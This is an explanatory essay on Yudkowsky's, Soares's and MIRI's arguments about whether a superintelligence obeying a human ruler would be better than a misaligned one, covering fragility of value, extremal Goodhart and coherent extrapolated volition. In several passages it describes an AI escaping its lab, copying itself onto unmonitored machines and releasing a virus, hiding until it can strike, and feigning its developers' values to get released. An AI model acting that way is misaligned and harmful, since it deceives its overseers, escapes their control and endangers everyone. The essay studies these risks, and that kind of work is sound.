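# Yudkowsky and MIRI on why human-controlled AI would be better than misaligned AI

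## The two futures being compared

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argue that a future run by an AI without human values would contain almost nothing worth having. Many readers conclude from this that even a dictator with an obedient AI would be preferable, since a dictator is at least a person and likes some of the things that people like. Whether they are right depends on what "obedient" means and how much of what is good a dictator would keep.

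### Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until 2013. Its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003, according to MIRI's history, he had realized that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. From 2006 Yudkowsky also wrote the blog posts that led to LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate still takes place.

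Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's usual co-author, left Google for MIRI in 2014 and is now its president (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Fortune). In an October 2026 podcast interview that Gioino describes, Soares said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left.

MIRI now says that its efforts failed to prevent the present emergency, and it asks the world to stop AI development until somebody works out how to make superhuman AI safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty drafted by its governance team, would have states halt dangerous advances and keep the safe AI they already have. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome with present methods, whoever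 builds the AI. MIRI began a public advertising campaign in November 2026. In *rcc's Shortform*, the forum user rcc (2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive as complaining that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it", and doubts that the campaign's video will persuade anyone new to the subject.

MIRI wants nobody to build a superhuman AI yet, even one that a ruler would control. Scher and colleagues also list misuse by malicious actors, alongside misaligned AI, among the dangers that have to pass before development resumes, which suggests they don't think human control is enough to make AI safe.

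Four texts carry most of the argument about what the future would be worth:

- In May 2004 Yudkowsky wrote about what a superhuman AI should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, predicted that the paper would be out of date by late June, then added a note that it had taken two days, though he thought the text still close to the mark.
- On January 29, 2009 he posted "Value is Fragile" on the value of a future without human values.
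- In 2022 Soares published an essay on how well the future would go with humans, aliens or a misaligned AI in charge of it.
- On September 16, 2025 the two men's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the anniversary with a post subtitled *One Year Closer*.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, such as designing a drug or persuading a general. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) includes economic, scientific and military ability in this definition. Soares compares a contest with a superintelligence to a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He is sure that Carlsen would win, but not which piece would give checkmate.

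An aligned AI pursues what some person or group wants, so calling an AI aligned is incomplete without saying whom it is aligned with. A taxi driver who honks at three in the morning because the passenger is in a hurry is aligned with the passenger, but not with the people asleep on the street.

Philosophers call things people want for their own sake terminal values, and things they want only as a means to something else instrumental values. People have many terminal values. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, consciousness, friendship, knowledge, adventure and a good reputation. Anyone who values a thing only as a means will drop it when a better means turns up. Someone who takes the bus every Sunday only to see her sister will stop taking it if the sister moves in next door. Likewise, an AI that feeds people only because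 it needs workers has no reason to keep feeding them once robots can do the work.

The paperclip maximizer is the standard example of an AI whose terminal value humans find worthless. In the example, a stationery firm wants more paperclips, and its AI ends up with the number of paperclips as its only terminal value. The AI buys steel, then builds mines, and eventually turns everything within reach into paperclips. According to what LessWrong calls the orthogonality thesis, a mind of any intelligence can have any goal, so greater intelligence makes the AI better at getting paperclips but gives it no reason to want something else. Writers in this debate also use "paperclips" loosely to mean any end product that nobody would value.

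A misaligned takeover happens when an AI whose goals nobody intended gains lasting control of the future. The AI does not need to hate humans to do this. MIRI (2024) compares humanity to crabgrass on the site of a planned parking lot, where the builders have nothing against the crabgrass but want the land.

### A ruler with an obedient machine, or a machine with its own goals

In one of the two futures, a superintelligence obeys a person or a government. That person might be a president or the head of the company that built the AI. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse, desert or change sides. This ruler would not need them, because a superintelligence could do the work of the police, the army and the engineers. It could also protect the ruler from rivals and perhaps from old age. The result would be a lock-in, in which one ruler or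 one set of values becomes permanent, and everyone else's fate would depend on what the ruler wanted.

In the other future, an AI with goals nobody chose takes control. MIRI expects such an AI to make itself indispensable, or to escape notice, until it can strike decisively. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines and eventually releases a virus. Soares has since said that a real one would probably be quicker. Afterwards no people are left, though there may be a great deal of industry, all of it directed at something like making paperclips.

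An AI could in principle take over and leave people alive, or take over while caring about some of what they care about. MIRI expects extinction, but in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson expects such an AI to pursue aims that humans would recognize and mostly approve of. He leans toward thinking that a human takeover would be worse.

The comparison also leaves out how likely each future is. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, applies his warning to anyone who builds smarter-than-human AI with "anything remotely like the current techniques". If he is right, a dictator who races to build an obedient superintelligence today will most likely get a disobedient one and die with everybody else. Ranking rule by a dictator above a future with a paperclip maximizer is therefore not advice to help the dictator.

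### Three things "human-aligned" can mean

People call an AI "human-aligned" without saying which humans they have in mind, or whether the AI follows those humans' words or their wishes. The phrase has at least three meanings in this debate:

- the AI carries out a ruler's literal orders;
- the AI does what the ruler would want after learning and thinking more, which one can call the ruler's considered wishes;
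- the AI does what all humankind would want after learning and thinking more.

A person's order can differ from their considered wish, even in small matters. In an example on LessWrong, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A follows his decision but doesn't give him the diamond he wants.

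Now replace Fred with a president, who tells a superintelligence that there must be no more protests in the capital.

If an AI that follows orders literally is told to make sure there are no protests in the capital, it looks for the surest way to do this, and by the next morning it has removed everyone who lives there.

An AI that follows the president's considered wishes first looks at why he gave the order. Suppose he is afraid of losing office and doesn't know that the crowds came out over the price of bread. If he had known, he would have wanted cheaper bread, so the AI arranges for it and the crowds go home. But suppose he knows about the bread, has thought about it for years, and still wants the organizers in prison. Then the AI puts them in prison. Knowing more would correct the president's mistakes, but it might not make him kinder, and much of the disagreement about human rulers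 is over whether it would.

An AI that follows the considered wishes of humankind takes into account the wishes of the president, the protesters and people abroad. It may let the protests go on, and it may conclude that hardly anyone, on reflection, wants this man to be president. Yudkowsky proposed an AI of this kind in 2004. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would act on what humans would collectively want if they knew more, thought faster and had matured together.

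*Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an article in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes one intermediate case, an AI that notices when some further fact might change its user's mind. Unless people have strong grounds to trust the AI's model of the user, it should warn the user and not act on its guess. The president would hear about the bread and then decide for himself. The AI at the top of the hierarchy does what "you (or everyone)" would have told it to do with its knowledge and intelligence. For someone living under the president, it matters a great deal whether the AI does what he would have wanted or what everyone would have wanted.

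People switch between these meanings often enough that Seth Herd titled a 2024 LessWrong post "Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion". The confusion distorts this comparison because, in the future with a human ruler, the AI follows his orders or, at best, his considered wishes. Reasons to think that humankind's considered wishes would lead somewhere good don't by themselves show that the ruler's would.

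### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that human control would be better has a weak version, that human control is better than a valueless future, and a strong version, that even bad human rule keeps most of what matters.

The two claims can be compared on a scale where a universe with nothing of worth in it scores 0 and the best future humankind could reach scores 100. The weak claim is that the ruler's future scores above 0, and the strong claim is that it scores above about 50. If the ruler's future scores 2, because he and a few hundred friends live well and everything else goes to waste, the weak claim is true and the strong claim is false. A future scores below 0 if it has so much suffering that an empty universe would be better, and if the ruler brought about such a future, even the weak claim would be false.

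Evidence for the weak claim doesn't necessarily support the strong one, because most of it concerns the AI. In his fragility argument, Yudkowsky claims that leaving out one part of human values can destroy nearly all the worth of the future. Someone who fully accepts this has a reason to score the misaligned AI's future near 0, but has learned very little about the ruler. To score the ruler's future, she needs to know what people want once nobody can refuse them, and whether he would leave room for anyone else's wishes. The fragility argument might even count against the strong claim, since a ruler's values can have parts missing too.

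The weak claim also has a gap, because it compares human rule with a valueless future, and a misaligned takeover leads to one only if MIRI is right about what the AI would want. If the AI kept enough of what humans care about to score 10, the ruler with a score of 2 would be the worse choice, even though the weak claim would still be true.

Where bad human rule falls on the scale affects which policies are worthwhile. A hypothetical policy might move ten percentage points of probability from a valueless AI takeover to bad human rule, but also move one point from the best future to bad human rule. If bad human rule scores 60, the policy gains 6 points of expected value and loses 0.4. If bad human rule scores 2, the policy gains 0.2 and loses 0.98, so it does more harm than good, even though human control is still better than a valueless future.

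## The argument that a future without human values is worth almost nothing

Yudkowsky gives his main reason for scoring a misaligned AI's future near 0 in a short blog post, *Value is Fragile* (2009). He writes that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have inherited human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. For example, someone who gives up a prejudice because she can't defend it is applying such a standard.

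Yudkowsky uses "worth" to mean worth to humans. A paperclip maximizer would place as little value on a galaxy full of happy people as humans would on a galaxy full of paperclips. He estimated that the claim relied on about three quarters of his writing for the blog Overcoming Bias. He left most of that support out of the post, so some steps of the argument have to come from elsewhere.

### Three minds that each lack one thing

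Most people would agree that a universe of paperclips is worthless. Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have nearly all human values and still ruin the future.

One of these minds has every human value except boredom. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. It might, for example, repeat a perfect dinner with friends, with the same jokes in the same order, in every galaxy it can reach.

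Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these.

The last mind cares about everything except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

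These examples go beyond complexity of value, the claim that no short rule captures what humans care about. They illustrate fragility, the claim that leaving out certain parts of human values could destroy nearly all the value. Something can be complex without being fragile. For example, a shopper who loses the mustard from a hundred-item list can still make dinner. According to LessWrong's article on complexity, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce 0% of the value rather than 95%, for instance if the missing bytes specified a conscious observer. Yudkowsky thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

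Most people will probably agree about the mind without consciousness, but the other two cases are more doubtful. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith reports that some of his friends endorse such values and would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or bliss with no contact with reality. If Yudkowsky is right, the futures these friends endorse would also be worth almost nothing.

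### Adding and multiplying

Whether a future that lacks one part of value is worthless depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a future's worth depends on novelty, contact with reality and conscious experience, each scored from 0 to 1, and that a future scores 1 on the first two but has no conscious beings in it. Multiplying the scores gives 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, while adding them gives 2 out of a possible 3, so two thirds of the value remains.

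Yudkowsky's argument about near-human minds depends on at least a few factors of value being multiplied together rather than added. The support for this is mostly the reader's reaction to the examples. Multiplying looks right for consciousness, since it is hard to name anything good about a discovery that nobody ever experiences. It looks less plausible for novelty. The ten-thousandth perfect dinner is still perfect for whoever is eating it, and someone who thinks this counts for something is treating novelty as one term in a sum.

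A paperclip maximizer, however, scores 0 on all three factors, so its overall score is 0 either way. The claim that a future of paperclips is worthless therefore doesn't depend on fragility. Fragility matters for near misses, where developers aim an AI at human values and it ends up with most of them.

An AI could also produce something that its goals leave out. A commenter on *On the fragility of values*, a LessWrong post that offers a toy model of the problem, pointed out that the modern economy makes plenty of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. Someone replied that such by-products are rare, since industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules that could exist.

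LessWrong's article gives a better reason to expect a future with zero value. A powerful AI stops pursuing whatever it wanted only as a means to something else. A weak AI that wants people to be happy may well give them more freedom, but one with the power to rearrange everything could produce happiness more efficiently by making a vast number of brains and setting each one to maximum happiness.

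### Why a clever mind would not correct itself

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence without human values would have no means of recognizing that replaying one dinner forever is stupid. If an AI believes a paper bridge will carry a truck, it learns otherwise when the truck falls in the river, but an AI that wants paperclips never gets a result that counts against wanting them. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions but not at goals that fit the training cases and go wrong elsewhere. He therefore expects AIs to become very good at science without developing good values.

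He also argues that boredom need not be universal, even though it probably evolved for a reason. An animal that never tries a new berry patch may miss a better one, but an AI can get the benefit of exploring without being bored. A visitor who has a month in a strange city and cares only about eating well should try several restaurants in the first week, then go to the best one every night until she leaves. Most people would be sick of it long before then, because evolution gave them a liking for novelty for its own sake, when a rule about when to explore would have been enough. Yudkowsky thinks that the great majority of possible maximizers would explore only as much as was useful, then spend nearly all their time on the best thing they had found.

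The same goes for love, curiosity and the rest. Natural selection favored whatever led to more offspring, and it happened to produce creatures that love their children and enjoy music without thinking about how to have more offspring. A different process, starting from different material, would produce a mind with different accidental values.

That is a good argument about minds in general, but developers don't pick a mind at random from all the possible ones. They train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models may pick up traits that humans have by accident. In October 2025, Kaj Sotala investigated on LessWrong where Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, got a desire to "not get too comfortable". This sounds at least a little like the human restlessness that Yudkowsky expected most artificial minds to lack. It is weak evidence, since a model can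 express a desire in conversation that would not guide it if it ran the world. But it makes "the vast majority of possible" minds a poor guide to the ones that companies are building.

### Who would make an alien future good

Yudkowsky expects some readers to find this view provincial and to ask why a galaxy of beings nothing like humans shouldn't pursue their own goals and find great value in them.

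Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he can't begin to share, trading in goods he can't imagine. He says this is what the future looks like if things go right, and the future he fears is a dull one. In his view, people who would welcome any alien future are picturing one with conscious beings who enjoy themselves, learn and make choices. Those are human requirements, though they seem too obvious to count as requirements. Even the wish to make room for many kinds of mind is a human value, which only some humans have and a paperclip maximizer lacks.

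He concludes from this that good things exist only where something that values them works to bring them about. This can't be right as a general rule, because evolution had no goals and still produced people who love each other. Yudkowsky himself calls this a moral miracle. His rule is more convincing for a world that one powerful optimizer already controls, because the optimizer puts every spare atom to use and leaves little room for good things to arise by accident.

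The reply to the cosmopolitan reader is therefore weaker than it first seems. It shows that an AI's future will contain joy or friendship only if something causes it to, and that intelligence alone won't, but it doesn't rule out other causes. If training gives an AI even a distorted version of what people care about, its future might be strange but good.

### Two goals that come apart at the extreme

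Whether a distorted version of human values would be good enough depends on what happens when a powerful AI pursues it. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. The variant called extremal Goodhart concerns pushing the target as far as it will go, which matters because two goals can agree in every ordinary case while completely different outcomes maximize them.

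Yudkowsky had already written a story about this, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which a man in a wheelchair has a machine that brings about any outcome he can specify. His mother is inside a burning building. He can't give the machine instructions in English, so he specifies that she should end up as far as possible from the center of the building. The machine achieves this by making the gas main explode, which throws her body high into the air.

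For the first fifty meters or so, every step toward the street takes the man's mother farther away and also makes her safer. After that, more distance does her no good, but the machine keeps moving her. With more power it could fling her out of the Solar System, which would satisfy his wish even better. If he forbids explosions, she could instead fall from a second-story window and break her neck. He wanted her alive, healthy and not terrified, and he would rather the dog survived too. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

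Carlsmith turns this into a general argument. A slightly wrong goal can agree with the right one in every situation anyone has examined. But a powerful optimizer searches far more situations, and in some of them the two goals no longer agree. If the goals are completely unrelated there, then a future that is the best possible by the wrong goal is no more likely to be good by the right one. We should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is something like a cloud of gas.

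Human moral theories may also agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger going from Balboa Park to West Oakland can take any of the trains, but farther on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Similarly, a utilitarian and a religious believer both give to charity, but in Alexander's telling, the utilitarian who follows his theory to its extreme fills the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer has everybody singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

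Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight. It needs an explanation of when and why the agreement between two goals breaks down, and so far the explanation is mostly a set of vivid examples. The argument also isn't specific to machines, so it can count against a human ruler's values too.

The argument also assumes that the AI never has enough. Someone who wants a warm house turns the heating up to 21 degrees and stops, and doubling her power wouldn't change that. Carlsmith asks whether an AI's values could level off in the same way. Discouragingly, a March 2025 LessWrong post reported that current language models systematically fail BioBlue, a set of tests based on biology and economics, in ways that resemble a runaway optimizer. In biology, the right amount of something, such as water or salt, is usually better than the largest amount, so a system that slides into maximizing gets these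 problems badly wrong. The tests were simplified, and failing them is very different from trying to fill the universe with one thing. But the results suggest that knowing about moderation, as the models certainly do, isn't enough to produce it.

### Noses and small errors

The best-known objection to the fragility argument concerns the kind of mistake an AI would make. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace points out that Yudkowsky's examples all remove a whole component of value. She writes that one could prove in the same way that human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But AI systems that learn to draw faces don't leave out the nose, and almost none of the portraits on a website of machine-made faces look odd. Someone trying to write down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a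 face might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009.

Grace also says that she can't think of a slight difference in values that would be a disaster. Her examples are an AI that has a slightly different idea of justice, or one that slightly prefers satisfaction to joy. People already differ from each other by that much, and the same person might end up with different values depending on how their thinking happened to go.

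The arithmetic partly supports her. If an AI gets each of the three factors to 0.9, their product is about 0.73, which nobody would call a catastrophe. With a hundred factors at 0.9, the product falls to about 0.00003. So multiplication can make small errors destroy almost all the value, but only if there are a great many factors and the AI falls short on most of them.

The toy model in *On the fragility of values* distinguishes two kinds of error: leaving out a value and adding an irrelevant one. It has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and a future is worth only as much as its lowest component. If the programmers forget autonomy, the AI leaves it at zero, and the future is worth zero. Suppose they include all hundred, but the AI's score also includes something irrelevant worth between 0 and 1. If the best possible future is worth 100, the AI will produce one worth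 at least 99. A future worth less than 99 would score below 100 even with the full extra point, while the best future would score at least 100.

This result holds only because the error is never larger than 1 in any future the AI could bring about. An AI that learns from examples has no such guarantee. Its error may be tiny where it had examples and huge in futures nobody has seen, which a superintelligence could reach. Extremal Goodhart is a worry about those futures.

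The portraits on the website are typical faces, whereas a maximizer would search for the one that scores highest. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of an image-recognition network as strongly as possible, they often get noise and dense patterns that no person would recognize. If a future AI searches for whatever scores highest on its learned idea of a good world, the result could be just as unrecognizable. If it instead produces worlds that resemble the good examples it learned from, as the portrait generator does with faces, Grace's optimism looks reasonable. She doubts that companies will want extreme maximizers in any case, since such systems would cause their users trouble even on a small scale.

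Grace allows for one exception: training might produce an AI that only pretends to have the values its developers want, so that they will release it. Its real values could then be almost anything, however well it fit the training examples.

Grace is right that the three minds Yudkowsky imagined in 2009 don't show that small errors are fatal. To show that, he needs either extremal Goodhart together with an AI that really does maximize, or an AI that deceives its makers. These possibilities aren't far-fetched, but his argument about boredom doesn't establish either one.

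### Understanding and caring

If someone asks a chatbot today whether to blow up a burning building to get an old woman out, it will say no and tell them to call the fire department, even though nobody had to write that rule down. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should think alignment is easier than they used to, given how well GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits.

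Yudkowsky thinks this misreads him. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the machine in the story isn't an AI. He wrote that the complexity of human values matters because of what one would have to get a superintelligence to want, not because of anything it would fail to understand. A con man may understand what a lonely widow wants better than her children do, and use that understanding to empty her bank account. Bensinger had made the point in the title of a 2013 LessWrong post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", so MIRI didn't make up this defense after language models arrived.

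Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected AIs to be ignorant of human values. He makes the narrower claim that MIRI used to consider it hard to specify those values in a form that people could inspect and use, and that a language model that gives sensible answers about right and wrong solves much of that problem.

Barnett seems right about this. Part of the old difficulty was that nobody could type out a thousand bytes of human morality without a mistake, and now a programmer can ask a model what would be good with one line of code. The problem of making an AI care about the answer remains. The answer also has to stay correct when a superintelligence searches for the future that the model would rate highest, which brings back the problem of the strange faces. And a model trained on what people write today will repeat today's opinions, while Yudkowsky's standard in 2004 was what people would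 want after much more thought.

The good behavior of current models is still some evidence that they care, and Davidson even argues that they are nicer than people. But this evidence is limited, because a model that cares and a model that has only learned what its developers like to see will behave the same way as long as the developers are in charge.

An AI might also care about humans only slightly. Carlsmith mentions a debate over whether a misaligned AI would be nice enough to leave people a tiny portion of the universe. That outcome would be worth almost nothing on the scale of all possible futures, but it would matter a great deal to the people who got to live. Soares's view of how AIs come by their goals gives little reason to count on it. He expects the first artificial minds to be made of badly connected parts, with their final behavior depending on how each mind happens to resolve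 its inner conflicts. A faint concern for humans could easily be lost in that process.

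## The argument that human control would keep something of value

According to the fragility argument, a future without human values is worth almost nothing. Even if that's true, a future with a human in charge might not be worth much, because human values could be necessary for a good future without being sufficient. The case for human control depends on their being closer to sufficient. Carlsmith points out this gap and gives Stalin as an example of a human who might steer the future badly.

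Three further premises would help close it. Humans share most of their psychology, so a ruler starts with most of the right values. His selfish wants are small compared with the universe, which leaves plenty for everyone else. And people revise their values when they learn and think more, so even a bad ruler might improve. Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger have stated versions of all three, though not to defend dictators.

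### A mind with all its parts

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that people take the shared ones for granted when they talk to each other. A father who tells his son to keep his little sister safe doesn't add that the boy mustn't lock her in a cupboard, because the boy knows what that would be like and doesn't want it for her.

Even a cruel ruler has most of these drives. He gets bored, he wants his friends to be real, and he would rather be conscious than not. So he isn't one of the incomplete minds in Yudkowsky's fragility argument, and a world he arranges for his own enjoyment will have at least one person enjoying it. That's nearly enough to establish the weak claim, provided he doesn't also fill the world with suffering.

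It gives less support to the strong claim, because people can have a drive without wanting others to satisfy theirs. For example, a ruler who can't stand boredom may not mind having a million bored guards.

People's drives also differ. In the comments on Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), one reader argues that evolution can keep several kinds of people in the same population. Psychopaths, for example, may do well while they are rare, because few people know how to deal with them, but do badly once everyone has learned how. Another reader says that Yudkowsky, who used to write about the "psychological unity of humankind", now seems to disavow it.

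### What is left when the ruler has enough

Bensinger stated the premise about selfish wants in the comments on Soares's 2022 essay. He predicted that an AI acting on his own considered wishes would do the same things as one acting on everyone's. One reason he gave was that the universe has so many resources that his selfish desires would be satisfied almost immediately, and the rest could go to the welfare of other minds.

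The size of the galaxy supports his argument. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so a ruler who kept a thousand of them for palaces and hunting grounds would be using about a millionth of one percent of the galaxy's stars.

But some selfish wants can never be fully satisfied. One of Habryka's commenters imagines a dictator who stores nearly all the resources he can reach so that he can live longer, and keeps only a small circle of people around him. Habryka replies that most people want children, and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos. Carlsmith considers it convenient to assume that people's selfish wants level off and that they then act mainly on their generous ones, and says the assumption needs evidence.

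Bensinger was also describing himself. He already cares about strangers, so he will spend any surplus on them once he has enough. But a man who has never cared about strangers could have everything he wants and still leave the surplus unspent.

### What the ruler would want after thinking about it

Whether such a man would start to care depends on how reflection would affect him. Yudkowsky's fullest account of reflection is his 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Its first condition is that people know more, as in the case of Fred and the diamond.

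In that example, Fred needs only one extra fact, but Yudkowsky's other conditions, such as thinking faster, change him more. Suppose Fred has designed an elaborate system of ropes and sticks for getting a banana. With another week to think, he would see that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough, and he would prefer that plan.

A further condition is that people are more like the people they wish they were. Fred now wants to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts others and has to be stopped, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to stop hating people one day. The AI works out that Fred would be horrified by the killing if he hated less, so it doesn't count the murder among his considered wishes.

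The example works because Fred already wants to be rid of his hatred. If a ruler is proud of his hatred, this condition would not remove it, and thinking faster might only make him act on it more thoroughly.

The AI also has to model people growing up together. Yudkowsky didn't want it to predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell, because he thought some of people's niceness comes from dealing with each other. Extrapolating a ruler by himself is close to what Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

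The AI then looks for wishes that agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, confused one held by 60%. It should be easier for people's future selves to stop something than to start it. If there's an 80% chance that our distant descendants will adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

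People could even use the process to get rid of the AI. Yudkowsky (2004) explained in a June email, *Re: Collective Volition*, that the AI should work out what extrapolated humankind would decide, which is broader than what humankind would want. Extrapolated humankind might decide to run some other program instead.

Yudkowsky argued that combining everyone's wishes would probably produce a kind result. The hatred between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast would cancel out, while the love that Gandhi and Martin Luther King had for everyone would add up. This is a good argument for including all of humanity, but it doesn't apply if the AI consults only a single ruler, because nobody else's hatred would be there to cancel his.

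Yudkowsky was also unsure that it would work for everyone. He worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be nice after extrapolation. The other 80% could agree to a rule that lets anybody with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule wouldn't hurt the people voting for it. He called this "a real possibility" and suggested that a Last Judge, one broad-minded person, might review the outcome beforehand and approve or reject it. If most people might not turn out to be nice, there is little reason to expect that one person chosen for his ability to seize power would.

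### Why the programmers get no extra votes

Yudkowsky opposed letting the people who build the AI prevent this by giving their own values more weight. He described them as "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he counted tampering with the result as taking over the world. He would let them switch the AI off but not steer it.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns a man named Dennis, who thinks it is only fair that he own the world. Yudkowsky asks readers to suggest a general policy for dealing with Dennis and says he will delete their own names from any advice they give. Without names, "give the world to Dennis" becomes "give the world to whoever asks for it", which hardly anyone wants.

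Yudkowsky also opposed building an AI on a short list of principles, however good they sounded. If programmers transferred only ten of 245 human drives, the AI would ignore the other 235. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", robots protect people from every danger and distress but disregard their liberty. Yudkowsky says that in such a future people are alive and safe, but "the future of humankind is lost".

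This matters for the strong claim, because a dictator's ideology is also a short list of principles. Around 2006 Yudkowsky said it would be folly to program an AI to implement communism or any other political system, because the AI would have no way to reconsider the decision if the system turned out badly. So he didn't think an AI would produce a good future merely because it followed some human's instructions.

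People used to ask Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first answered that they would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He thought well-meaning university researchers would fill it with something equally worthless, and that the researchers were likely to build an AI first.

But then he supposes the terrorists are good enough to solve the technical problem. In that case, he says, "Humanity is not automatically screwed." People that careful might also fear getting the future of Islam wrong. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen. The best they can do is tell him not to trust his present opinions and to include the considered wishes of the whole world. Then they realize they should follow this advice themselves.

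Yudkowsky's story is hopeful, but everyone is saved because he gave the terrorists humility. Technical care doesn't guarantee humility, since a bomb-maker can check every wire twice without wondering whether he should be making a bomb. The good outcome also comes from the terrorists' decision not to rule, so the story doesn't show that the world would be fine if they ruled.

### Soares's odds

In his 2022 essay, Soares estimated how well humans would do. With Bensinger's help, he sorted possible futures into seven bins and gave rough odds for four scenarios. In the first, humans work out how to aim a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, they somehow never build one. In the third, the future belongs to aliens who have aligned their own superintelligence. In the fourth, it belongs to a misaligned AI that humans built.

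For humans who never build a superintelligence, and whom no aliens disturb, his odds from best to worst were 10:50:2:5:5:1:~0. He also gave a version in which aliens might turn up, with odds of 1:5:7:5:14:1:~0. As percentages, these come to:

| Outcome | Meaning | No aliens | Aliens possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less, but at least as good as glorious, merely human civilizations everywhere | 68% | 15% |
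| Pretty good | At least as good as fairly happy lives of 2022 everywhere | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious meh | Worse, but no worse than an empty universe, with many conscious beings | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no consciousness | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 | about 0 |

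The second set is worse because Soares gives humans only a 20% chance of keeping control. He gives evolved aliens 50% and an AI built by aliens 30%.

He put practically all his probability on utopia if humans had a fully aligned superintelligence. He expected aliens to produce mostly "pretty good" or "meh" futures, since evolution might have given them some values like ours. He expected a misaligned AI to produce a wasteland of molecular squiggles, which he calls paperclips, and was about 90% confident that fewer than one in a hundred such AIs would be conscious. He described all these figures as off the cuff.

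None of the four scenarios is a dictatorship. In the first, the AI pursues what humanity would ideally want, but an AI that follows a ruler's orders might not. The second comes closer because it relies on ordinary people without an AI to improve them. Its estimated chance of a "pretty good" future or better is 85%.

But those odds depend on people being able to leave. Soares pictures pilgrims who set off for other stars to try something new when their old society goes wrong. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that humanity gets stuck in a bad state, and he mentions a stable totalitarian regime as one way to cripple the future permanently. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could stop anyone from leaving, so Soares's optimism about humans is a poor guide to life under such a ruler.

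Around the same time, Soares urged AI developers not to leave their fingerprints on the future. He thought a small group might have to use an early aligned AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous ones, but that the group should then hand the larger decisions to some process that lets people's morals improve. He said it would be an enormous tragedy if any modern society made its present values permanent, and asked readers to imagine that the Romans had done so two thousand years ago.

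He was fairly hopeful that the developers would hand over power. The alignment researchers he knew all wanted to, and he thought that anyone sane enough to solve alignment would probably see why they should. That may be true of his colleagues, but the argument wouldn't apply to a general who took over their laboratory, because the general wouldn't have needed to solve alignment.

### A ruler who leaves one percent

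When Soares calls lock-in a tragedy, he's comparing it with the best that humanity could do, so he can still prefer it to paperclips. The two comparisons can lead to very different judgments of the same outcome.

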